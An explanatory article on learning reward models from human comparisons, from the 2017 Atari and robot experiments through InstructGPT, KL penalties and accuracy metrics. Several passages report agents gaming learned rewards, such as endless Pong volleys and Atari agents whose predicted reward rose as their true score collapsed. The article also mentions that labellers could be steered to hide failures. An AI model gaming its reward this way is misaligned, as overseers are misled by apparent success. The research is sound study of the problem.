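# Learning Reward Models from Human Preferences Alone

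## Learning a task from comparisons alone

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods in which people teach a system a task by comparing samples of its behaviour. A person looks at two short video clips, or two written answers, and picks the better one. A program uses hundreds or thousands of these choices to estimate a function that scores behaviour, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. Nobody has to write a formula for success or demonstrate the task. With language models, the approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it helped turn programs that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions.

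Most later work builds on a 2017 version of the method, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested on simulated robots and Atari video games. In most of those experiments, the researchers hid the task's true score from the learner so they could use it afterwards to check how much of the task the learner had picked up from comparisons.

### Agent, reward and return in a game of Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. A program that controls the right-hand paddle is the *agent*, and the game is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (here, the last few frames of the screen) and responds with an action, such as moving the paddle up or down. It chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network with adjustable weights. A sequence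 of observations and actions is a *trajectory*, and a short stretch of one is a *trajectory segment*, or *clip*.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also supplies a number at every step, the *reward*. In Pong, the reward is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one and 0 the rest of the time. A reward that the task itself supplies is an *environment reward*. The *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the standard definition, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37, of a point won immediately. The learning algorithm runs the policy, works out which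 actions tended to precede high returns, adjusts the policy's weights to make those actions more likely, and repeats this over millions of steps.

Pong's score expresses quite well what a person wants from a Pong player, but many tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that earns the reward without doing what anyone wanted. The *intended reward* is the function that would express what people want, and usually nobody can observe it. A *proxy reward* is any reward that training uses in its place, whether a programmer wrote it by hand or a program learned it. A *reward model* is a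 learned proxy reward.

Having a person reward the agent directly would take too much time, because deep reinforcement learning uses hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and the person would have to watch all of it. With a reward model, people judge only a few clips. The model generalises from their judgments, and the agent trains on the model's scores.

### Turning choices into a score

To learn a reward from choices one needs an assumption about how the two are related. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(o,a)$ for the reward that the model assigns to taking action $a$ after observation $o$, and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

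$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Each sum is the total predicted reward over one clip. Suppose the first clip sums to 3 and the second to 1. The probability that the first clip is preferred is then $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, which is 20.09 divided by 22.80, or 0.88. Dividing top and bottom by $e^3$ gives $1/(1+e^{-2})$, so only the difference of 2 matters, and clips with sums of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting the chance that one player beats another from the difference between their ratings.

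The formula can also be derived from economics. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, start from a person who perceives each option's reward plus some random noise and picks the option with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. Under this model, people often misjudge which option is better when the rewards are close, but rarely when they are far apart.

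Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to minimize the *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how much its predictions disagree with the recorded choices. For one comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person chose. In the example, if the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the person picks the second, it is −ln 0.12, about 2.13. Differentiating the loss shows that training pushes the predicted reward up at each step of the chosen clip, and down equally at each step of the rejected clip. The push is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the chosen clip, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The comparisons don't identify which moment of a clip decided the choice, so the model has to learn this from many clips, some with a given event in them and some without.

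Over many repeated judgements, the predicted probabilities approach the rates at which people choose, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains for the same loss. If 88 people in 100 prefer the first clip, the best-fitting gap in reward between the two clips is about 2.

A single score for each answer cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three people and three answers in which each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Pooling many people's choices into one reward model therefore assumes that such cycles are rare or unimportant. The formula is still used despite this weakness, including in related problems. *RENEW* (2026) applies it to comparisons between clips to improve a learned simulator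 of the environment.

### The method of 2017

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the sum of predicted rewards. In the second, the program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person to compare. In the third, the program refits the reward model to all the answers so far, or to the latest 3,000 for the Atari games. The first process then uses the new reward model, so the reward keeps changing slightly, and the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with such changes.

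Each clip lasts between one and two seconds. The person can choose the left clip or the right one, declare a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Contractors typically took three to five seconds per query. The team preferred comparisons to numerical ratings because people's comparisons were much more consistent. It chose clips over single frames because an observer needs a moment to understand a situation.

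The program trains three reward predictors, normalises the output of each, and gives the agent the average as its reward. Normalising is necessary because comparisons fix neither the zero point nor, under this scheme, the useful scale of the reward. Each predictor trains on its own resampled version of the data, in which some comparisons appear twice and others not at all. The spread between the three predictions is a rough measure of uncertainty. To choose queries, the program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends the person those on which the predictors disagree most. The researchers call this a crude approximation, and in their tests it did worse on some tasks than picking pairs at random.

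People also hit the wrong key sometimes. If the model's sums differ by 10 when this happens, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, enough for one answer to distort the fit. The team therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the original plus 0.05, which turns 0.88 into 0.84 and keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. The loss from a wrong answer on an obvious pair is then at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.

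As a last precaution, Christiano and colleagues changed the environments themselves. A simulated robot task usually ends the episode when the robot falls over, and an Atari game ends when the player runs out of lives. These endings reveal part of the task even when the reward is hidden, because the length of an episode depends on how well the agent is doing (the exact mechanism depends on the missing zero point). The researchers removed the endings from the robot tasks and added a penalty to the hidden reward instead, so that the agent could learn about falling only from the answers to its queries. In the Atari games, they withheld the signals for a lost life and a finished game, and covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle. They also deleted a term in the robots' reward that penalised large torques, because a person watching a video cannot see a torque.

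### What the hidden scores revealed

The experiments compared three sources of guidance: the real environment reward, comparisons by people, and comparisons by a *simulated labeller*. A simulated labeller is a program that checks the environment reward earned in two clips and always picks the higher one. Researchers use it in place of a person when they want many runs without human labelling.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the same algorithm on the real reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than with the real reward, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the learned function may guide the agent earlier because it gives some reward for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Results with learned rewards varied more between runs, but average performance was comparable.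 Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant robot, where they were considerably better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

As the detail about Ant suggests, the contractors got their goals from the instructions. They read a description of one or two sentences and a guide to good and bad events, and for the Atari games they first had to play for five minutes themselves. The experiments therefore test whether people can convey a known goal through comparisons alone, and on the robot tasks they largely could. However, the human results come from a single run per task, while the results for the other conditions are averaged over five runs. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers made the comparisons. The precise ratios between human and simulated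 labels therefore deserve little weight.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons were enough to train an agent that matched or nearly matched one trained on the real score. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on simulated comparisons also reached that level, but slowly. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never did, although they improved a great deal. Human labellers answered 5,500 queries per game, and agents trained on their answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. The Qbert agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting randomly passes other cars so rarely that the real score gives it almost nothing to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the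 agent trained on their answers beat the same type of algorithm trained on the score.

The researchers then turned to behaviour for which no reward function existed. They taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with 900 queries and less than an hour of one person's time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300. Because there was no score to measure these behaviours against, the evidence consists of videos. The team estimated that even 5,000 labels for an Atari game would cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

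Further tests removed one component of the method at a time. The most informative test changed when the comparisons were collected. Normally, the program requests comparisons throughout training. In this test, it collected them all at the start, while the agent still moved at random, and then trained the agent on the resulting reward model. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, and it repeated the same exchange in extremely long volleys.

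The simulated labeller in this test answered every comparison correctly, so human error cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to a shift in what the agent encounters as it improves, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward and the agent then maximised that part. A paddle moving at random loses points constantly and seldom wins one, so the early clips probably showed a lot about missing the ball and very little about beating the opponent. A model can fit those clips well and still predict reward poorly in situations that only a competent player reaches. The team concluded that human feedback should in general be interleaved with training rather than supplied once in advance.

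### From clips to text

The same scheme applies to language models. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) treats choosing the next token as an action, the prompt plus the text written so far as the state, and a complete response as an episode. The policy is the language model. People compare two responses to the same prompt instead of two clips, and the reward model assigns one number to a whole response.

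*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which gave the method its familiar form. In the first stage, supervised training, the team trained the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses written by about 40 contractors. The later stages therefore start with a policy that already produces sensible text, whereas the Pong agent started from random movement.

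The next step is to train the reward model, which is a copy of the supervised model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The loss is the same as in the robot experiments, except that it uses the score of a whole response instead of the sum over a clip. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose rankings were in the training data, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors.

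In the last stage, which uses no human labels, the policy writes responses to another 31,000 prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more likely, while keeping each update small. Labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

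One part of this stage has no counterpart in the 2017 method. The policy pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The measure of drift is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which expresses how differently two models distribute probability over the same possible outputs. To compute it, take outputs that the new model produces, ask how many times more likely each one is under the new model than under the old, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. If the old model chose between two answers evenly and the new one picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. The reward that the policy actually trains on is then

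$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the supervised model. The number β sets how much drift costs. With β at 0.05, the value in most of the runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a response that has become eight times likelier than it was loses 0.05 × ln 8, roughly 0.1, from its score.

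*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those that the reward model saw in training. The second effect addresses the problem that the Pong agent ran into, and is an alternative to collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

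An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used both remedies. It applied the KL penalty throughout and varied when the labels were collected. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 comparisons collected at the start worked as well as comparisons collected during training. For summarising Reddit posts the timing mattered, and labellers preferred the policy with ongoing labels 71% of the time. The penalty alone did not make early labels good enough on this harder task. Later projects fell between collecting all labels at the start and collecting them continuously. Stiennon and colleagues gathered comparisons in large batches and retrained between them. Their summariser of 1.3 billion parameters beat the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned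 only by imitation. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the supervised models and only some from policies trained further.

The penalty discourages large departures from the starting model but doesn't prevent them. Zeng and colleagues show that if training reached the exact optimum of this objective, each response's probability would equal its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is one. A response that the starting model could never produce would stay impossible. But at β = 0.05, a one-point lead in reward over another response would multiply a response's odds against it by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. Real training only approximates the optimum, but the calculation shows that the reward model keeps a lot of influence despite the penalty.

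Comparisons can also be used without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the same equations so that the policy can train on the comparisons directly. Basic DPO does not sample new responses from the policy during training, so its results depend heavily on how well the given comparisons cover the possible responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classes both RLHF and direct methods such as DPO as types of preference fine-tuning.

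### Where a reward already exists

Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers mostly report results on established benchmarks that come with a reward function, while anyone who builds a real application has to supply one. What a reward model has to do depends on how much of a reward the practical task already provides.

Some tasks, such as doing a backflip or writing a good summary, come with no reward from the environment, so the reward model is the only training target. In other tasks the environment provides a reward, but it arrives too rarely to learn from, as in Enduro, or omits part of what people care about. Human judgements can replace or supplement such a reward, though Zhang and colleagues noted in 2019 that good ways of combining the two had yet to be worked out. For many mathematics and programming problems, an automatic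 check can determine whether an answer is right. Developers of reasoning models can train on this check and do without a reward model for that part of the work, as Zeng and colleagues describe.

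## What is lost when the environment gives no reward

The score in a game of Pong defines success for the learner, and it is available at every step with no work beyond running the game. After training, it measures how good the policy is. If the agent was trained on something else, such as a reward model, the score also shows whether the agent learned the wrong behavior as a result. Human comparisons are a good way to state a goal, but using them as feedback takes a lot of human time. People can use them to evaluate a finished policy or detect a faulty reward model only if they keep watching what the policy does.

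### Stating the goal

Comparisons can convey goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, as the backflipping Hopper showed, because the labeller only has to recognise the better attempt. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) also see an advantage in treating a reward function as only one piece of evidence about what the designer wants, alongside demonstrations and comparisons. Otherwise, a learning algorithm takes the function as correct in every situation, including those the designer never considered.

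Comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. A model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include pairs of clips that link the values in between. In Seaquest, comparisons did not convey how much more reward the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. Most of these labels came from a simulated labeller, which probably made the problem worse. The Bradley-Terry formula infers the size of a gap partly from how often people pick the worse clip, and a labeller that never picks it doesn't provide that information.

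Unlike a score from the environment, preference labels also depend on who gives them. In a human study for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), watching a single video about the agent before labelling significantly shifted people's preferences. Showing labellers what the agent can really do may improve their answers, but the researchers warn that someone could use the same technique to hide an agent's failures and steer the labels.

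### A few hundred bits an hour

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. At three to five seconds per query, a person gives 720 to 1,200 answers an hour. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 and estimate that preferences supply only "a few hundred bits per hour".

Simple arithmetic shows why the figure is lower than 750. If the reward model already gives one clip an 88% chance of winning, the answer carries 0.53 bits on average. Mistakes reduce the total as well. The human labellers in these experiments erred on 5% to 10% of pairs. A one-bit answer that comes out wrong 10% of the time conveys 0.53 bits, and at 5% it conveys 0.71, so 750 such answers amount to between 400 and 535 bits. (Allowing ties raises the ceiling to 1.58 bits per answer, which doesn't change the picture much.)

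The simulator generates experience much faster than people can label it. Each agent took 50 million steps, the equivalent of more than 900 hours of play. When people did the labelling, they answered a batch of queries about every six hours, during which the agent took about 1.2 million steps. The game could therefore have supplied about 200,000 rewards in the hour that a person needs for 750 comparisons, though many would have been predictable zeros, so the count overstates the information in them. People also see very little of the agent's behaviour. The largest labelling budget was 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps, so the total is 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of the agent's experience.

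A reward model partly closes this gap because it can score all 50 million steps at machine speed, but more than 99% of those scores are extrapolations.

The number of bits in feedback is also a crude measure of its usefulness. A person can reward progress that the built-in reward ignores, as labellers did for the Ant and Enduro tasks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. An agent may learn more from a few hundred such judgements than from many rewards of zero.

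### What comparisons cost in theory

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied mathematically how much a learner loses when feedback gets sparser. They consider a reward after every step, a single total at the end of each episode (an *outcome reward*), and a comparison between two whole episodes. For outcome rewards, they construct an algorithm that comes within ε of the best possible return after a number of episodes that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

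$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ measures the size of the families of functions that the algorithm searches (roughly their number of adjustable parameters), and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard the environment is to cover. Halving the permitted shortfall ε quadruples the number of episodes. A version of the algorithm that receives only comparisons has a guarantee of the same form. So under the theorem's assumptions, replacing numerical rewards with yes-or-no comparisons increases the number of episodes needed by at most a constant factor and some logarithmic factors.

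The assumptions are substantial:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the true total reward of each episode.
- The functions that the algorithm searches include close approximations of the true reward function and of the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy can still expect from each situation. Theorists call this *realizability*.
- If one takes any candidate value function and any candidate reward function and computes the value one step earlier, a further family of functions available to the algorithm contains a close match for the result. This is *Bellman completeness*.
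- The environment has bounded *coverability*. For each step of an episode, there is some fixed mix of situations and actions such that no candidate policy reaches any of them more than $C_{\text{cov}}$ times as often as they occur in the mix.

The constant factor in the proof is $4e^{2\beta}/\beta^2$, where β measures how sharply the labeller responds to differences in reward. Chen and colleagues scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the labeller prefers an episode with reward 1 to an episode with reward 0 only 73% of the time, and the constant is about 30, its lowest value. At β = 5, the labeller prefers the better episode 99% of the time, and the constant is about 3,500. These are upper bounds, and a real learner may need far fewer labels. Still, two methods can be equivalent "up to a constant" even if one needs thousands of times more data than the other.

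The algorithm also differs from the methods people use. It chooses a reward function and a value function together, favours optimistic estimates so that the agent explores, and requires an optimisation that the researchers call computationally inefficient. For outcome rewards, Chen and colleagues show that the usual practice of fitting the reward model separately beforehand can trap the agent in a region where its data never become informative, so that in the worst case no number of episodes is enough.

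Finally, the theorem shows that comparisons do as well as outcome rewards, but outcome rewards can themselves do much worse than rewards at every step. When coverability is bounded, the gap between outcome and per-step rewards is only about a factor of $H$. But the researchers also construct a family of two-step problems, with rewards that depend on $d$ features, in which a learner with per-step rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and a learner with outcome rewards needs a number that grows exponentially in $d$. They describe comparisons as a weaker form of outcome feedback, so a learner with comparisons should do no better on these problems. All these results count episodes and leave out the human time that feedback takes. In a simulator, an outcome reward takes no human time, whereas each comparison takes a person several seconds.

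### Nine Atari games without a score

Ibarz and colleagues tested learning from comparisons in games where the agent has trouble producing clips worth comparing. If the agent only moves at random, its clips look much the same, and the labeller has no basis for preferring one. To address this, they added demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the agent first learned to imitate these. It then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons, 500 at the start and up to 6,300 more during training. In some runs, the program generated extra labels by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

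Six of the nine games came from the 2017 experiments. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, were added because they are hard to explore. Agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Hero, extra comparisons helped only when the agent also had demonstrations. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

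Demonstrations made little difference in most of the other games and hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly. With only about 1,000 comparisons added, agents outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro they also outperformed the expert, which even perfect imitation could not do.

The next table compares average scores for the same learning algorithm with each of two sources of reward. The learned reward came from 6,800 simulated comparisons plus the automatic labels. Both sets of agents had demonstrations.

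| Game | Trained on learned reward | Trained on game score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward did worse in seven games, and much worse in Hero and Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues object that this is not a fair test of comparisons, since the learned reward used feedback on less than 1% of the agent's steps. They say that an agent that saw the true score on only 1% of its steps would do very poorly, but they report no figures for this. The objection is reasonable when comparing how much an agent learns from each piece of feedback. But for someone choosing how to train an agent, the score is valuable partly because it is abundant, and the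 table gives an idea of how much performance is lost without it.

In Seaquest, the reward model was only part of the problem. As in the 2017 experiments, a small penalty replaced the end of an episode. The agent could earn more than it lost by staying under water and shooting, so it never learned to resurface.

### Finding out what went wrong

Ibarz and colleagues give four possible causes when an agent trained on comparisons plays badly. The reward model may fail to fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the predicted reward, the labellers may make mistakes, or the labellers may want something other than what the game rewards. The last two causes arise only with human labellers.

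To tell these apart, the researchers plotted the learned reward against the game score over stretches of play. With simulated labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, which ruled out a bad fit as the usual cause. In Enduro, the agent played well even though the model's loss on the comparisons was more than four times the lowest possible value. The simulated labeller distinguished clips that differed by a single point, and the model missed many of these distinctions but learned to recognise important events such as crashes.

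To study mistakes, the team had the simulated labeller give wrong answers at various rates. At the human error rate of 5% to 10%, the effect was small in most games but serious in Montezuma's Revenge. Differences between the labellers' goals and the game's also mattered. Labellers of Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

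These results weaken the hope that people's judgements will guide learning better than the built-in reward. Human labels beat simulated ones only in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as good in most other games, though each human result again comes from a single run. The labellers favoured clips in which the agent was exploring in a particular direction, seemingly to help it, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

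In another experiment, the team froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch, with no further human labels. This did not help significantly in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier than one that is still changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They found behaviour that the model scored highly but the game did not, and as training continued, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. The researchers link such exploits to the model's imprecision over short intervals, which matters in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed rewards.

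These exploits did not persist while labelling continued. Performance sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, but once the bad behaviour became common, it appeared in the clips and the labeller could mark it down. People can therefore catch some of the failures that a score would reveal, but they have to keep labelling and recognise the behaviour as bad from a clip of less than two seconds. A developer with neither a score nor fresh labels would have seen only the predicted reward rising, which looks like success.

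### The hidden score in research

Ibarz and colleagues could make all these diagnoses because they had the Atari score. Most research on learning without rewards relies on a hidden benchmark reward in the same way, and often on simulated labellers too. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref* that a benchmark has to evaluate algorithms quickly, which makes real human input prohibitive. They considered perfectly consistent simulated labellers unrealistic, so they built ones with a range of human failings. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses a program to simulate several users with different tastes, and corrupts their labels with noise from *B-Pref*, such as outright mistakes, skipped queries and short-sighted judgements.

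A benchmark can also reveal its goal when the reward is hidden. Shah and colleagues cite agents driven purely by curiosity, which tend to score well on Atari games without receiving a reward, because an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies and sees nothing new. They also cite an imitation learner on the Hopper robot that was given a constant reward and reached about a third of expert performance, because it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright. A method that learned nothing from its labels could therefore score fairly well on such tasks. Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings for this reason, but endings are only one way a benchmark can reveal its goal. The survey of earlier work in *BEDD* (2023) concludes that on most of the usual benchmarks, human feedback is not critical for working out what the task is.

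The BASALT competition tried to do without a hidden reward. Shah and colleagues set four tasks in the video game Minecraft, including finding a cave and building a house in the style of the surrounding village without damaging anything. Each task had a description in plain English and no reward function. People who had read the description watched videos of two agents and decided which had done better, and a rating system called TrueSkill turned their decisions into scores. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the 2022 competition ranked entries in the same way. Comparisons can therefore grade finished policies as well as train them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that different people will not give exactly the same verdicts, and that judges may overlook things that matter or give weight to things that don't. The grading also needs new human work for each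 new agent, whereas a score function needs none.

Some recent studies use real labellers, but they are small and most still rely on a hidden reward. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), 25 people answered six queries per robot task, and the researchers judged the learned rewards by their correlation with ground-truth rewards. In the study for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten reinforcement learning practitioners received a metric to judge by and a tiebreaker. The researchers counted answers that contradicted the true reward as mistakes, and they say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips on a screen that displayed each clip's true return as a reference for close cases, so their labels cannot show how people would judge without that number.

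*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tests simulated feedback more directly, although its eight participants rated single trajectories rather than comparing pairs. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar environment returns, but the performance gap between training on human and on simulated ratings was small. This result mildly supports using simulated labellers on simple control tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the intended reward is uncertain.

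*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that labellers in real use do not have the ground-truth reward. The researchers trained people to judge clips the way a particular formula assumes they do. Training people to judge by *regret*, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best possible, produced reward functions that led to near-optimal performance more often. Training them to judge by the total reward in a clip led to comparatively poor results.

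The hidden reward can also enter an experiment through the choice of settings. Researchers commonly try several values for a learning algorithm's settings, such as the size of each update, and keep the best. If "best" means the highest true return, the published result depends on information that a real user lacks, even if every label came from a person. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) reports results on three simulated robot tasks under two rules for choosing settings. The first rule picks the policy with the highest true return, and the second picks the reward model that predicts the most comparisons correctly. The paper presents its method's smaller loss of performance under the second rule as a practical advantage, because a developer can apply that rule without any ground-truth reward.

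## Why accuracy becomes the measure of success

A developer can test a reward model by setting some comparisons aside, training the model on the rest, and measuring the share of the set-aside choices it predicts correctly. This share is the model's *accuracy*. Much of the research on learning from comparisons is about raising accuracy, or reaching the same accuracy with fewer labels.

### What accuracy measures

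Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, give an exact definition. Take a set $S$ of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The accuracy of a reward model $r$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S} \mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{1}[r(x,y^+) = r(x,y^-)]$$

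The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a correctly ordered pair counts as one point and a tie counts as half a point. Random scores give 50% accuracy on average.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, whereas the cross-entropy loss also depends on the gap between them. A correct pair with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and a correct pair with a gap of 0.1 has a loss of 0.64, but both add the same amount to accuracy. A mistake with a large gap has a much higher loss than one with a small gap, so a few large-gap mistakes can make the loss worse while accuracy improves.

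*Calibration* measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model predicts an 88% chance that people will prefer a particular answer in each of a thousand pairs, they should choose that answer in about 880 of them. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged but make the model far too confident. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that models trained on graded labels, which record how strongly a person prefers one answer, were better calibrated and made fewer confident predictions when the answers differed only slightly.

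Two further measures compare the reward model with the intended reward. Suppose three answers to a prompt have intended rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and the policy learns to give the answer the reward model scores highest. The policy's regret is 10 minus the intended reward of that answer.

| Model's scores for the three answers | Accuracy | Correlation with intended reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
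| 0, 1, 2 | 100% | 0.91 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 67% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 67% | 0.09 | 9 |

The last two models each get one pair in three wrong. Misordering the two poor answers does no harm here, but ranking a poor answer above the good one loses nine points. Correlation and regret are closer to what a developer cares about, but nobody can compute them without the intended reward.

### The case for accuracy

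The reasoning that leads researchers to concentrate on accuracy has four premises:

- The reward model is the only route by which the task reaches the policy.
- Nobody can observe the intended reward.
- Held-out comparisons are the only cheap test of a reward model.
- A reward model that agrees better with those comparisons will train a better-behaved policy.

When a policy trains only on a reward model's scores, the first premise is true almost by design. Some information can reach the policy in other ways, such as through episodes that end when a robot falls or demonstrations that a language model imitates beforehand. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the learned policy as heavily dependent on the quality of the learned reward. The premise assumes a separate reward model, which some methods don't use.

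Outside benchmarks with a hidden score, the intended reward is indeed out of reach.

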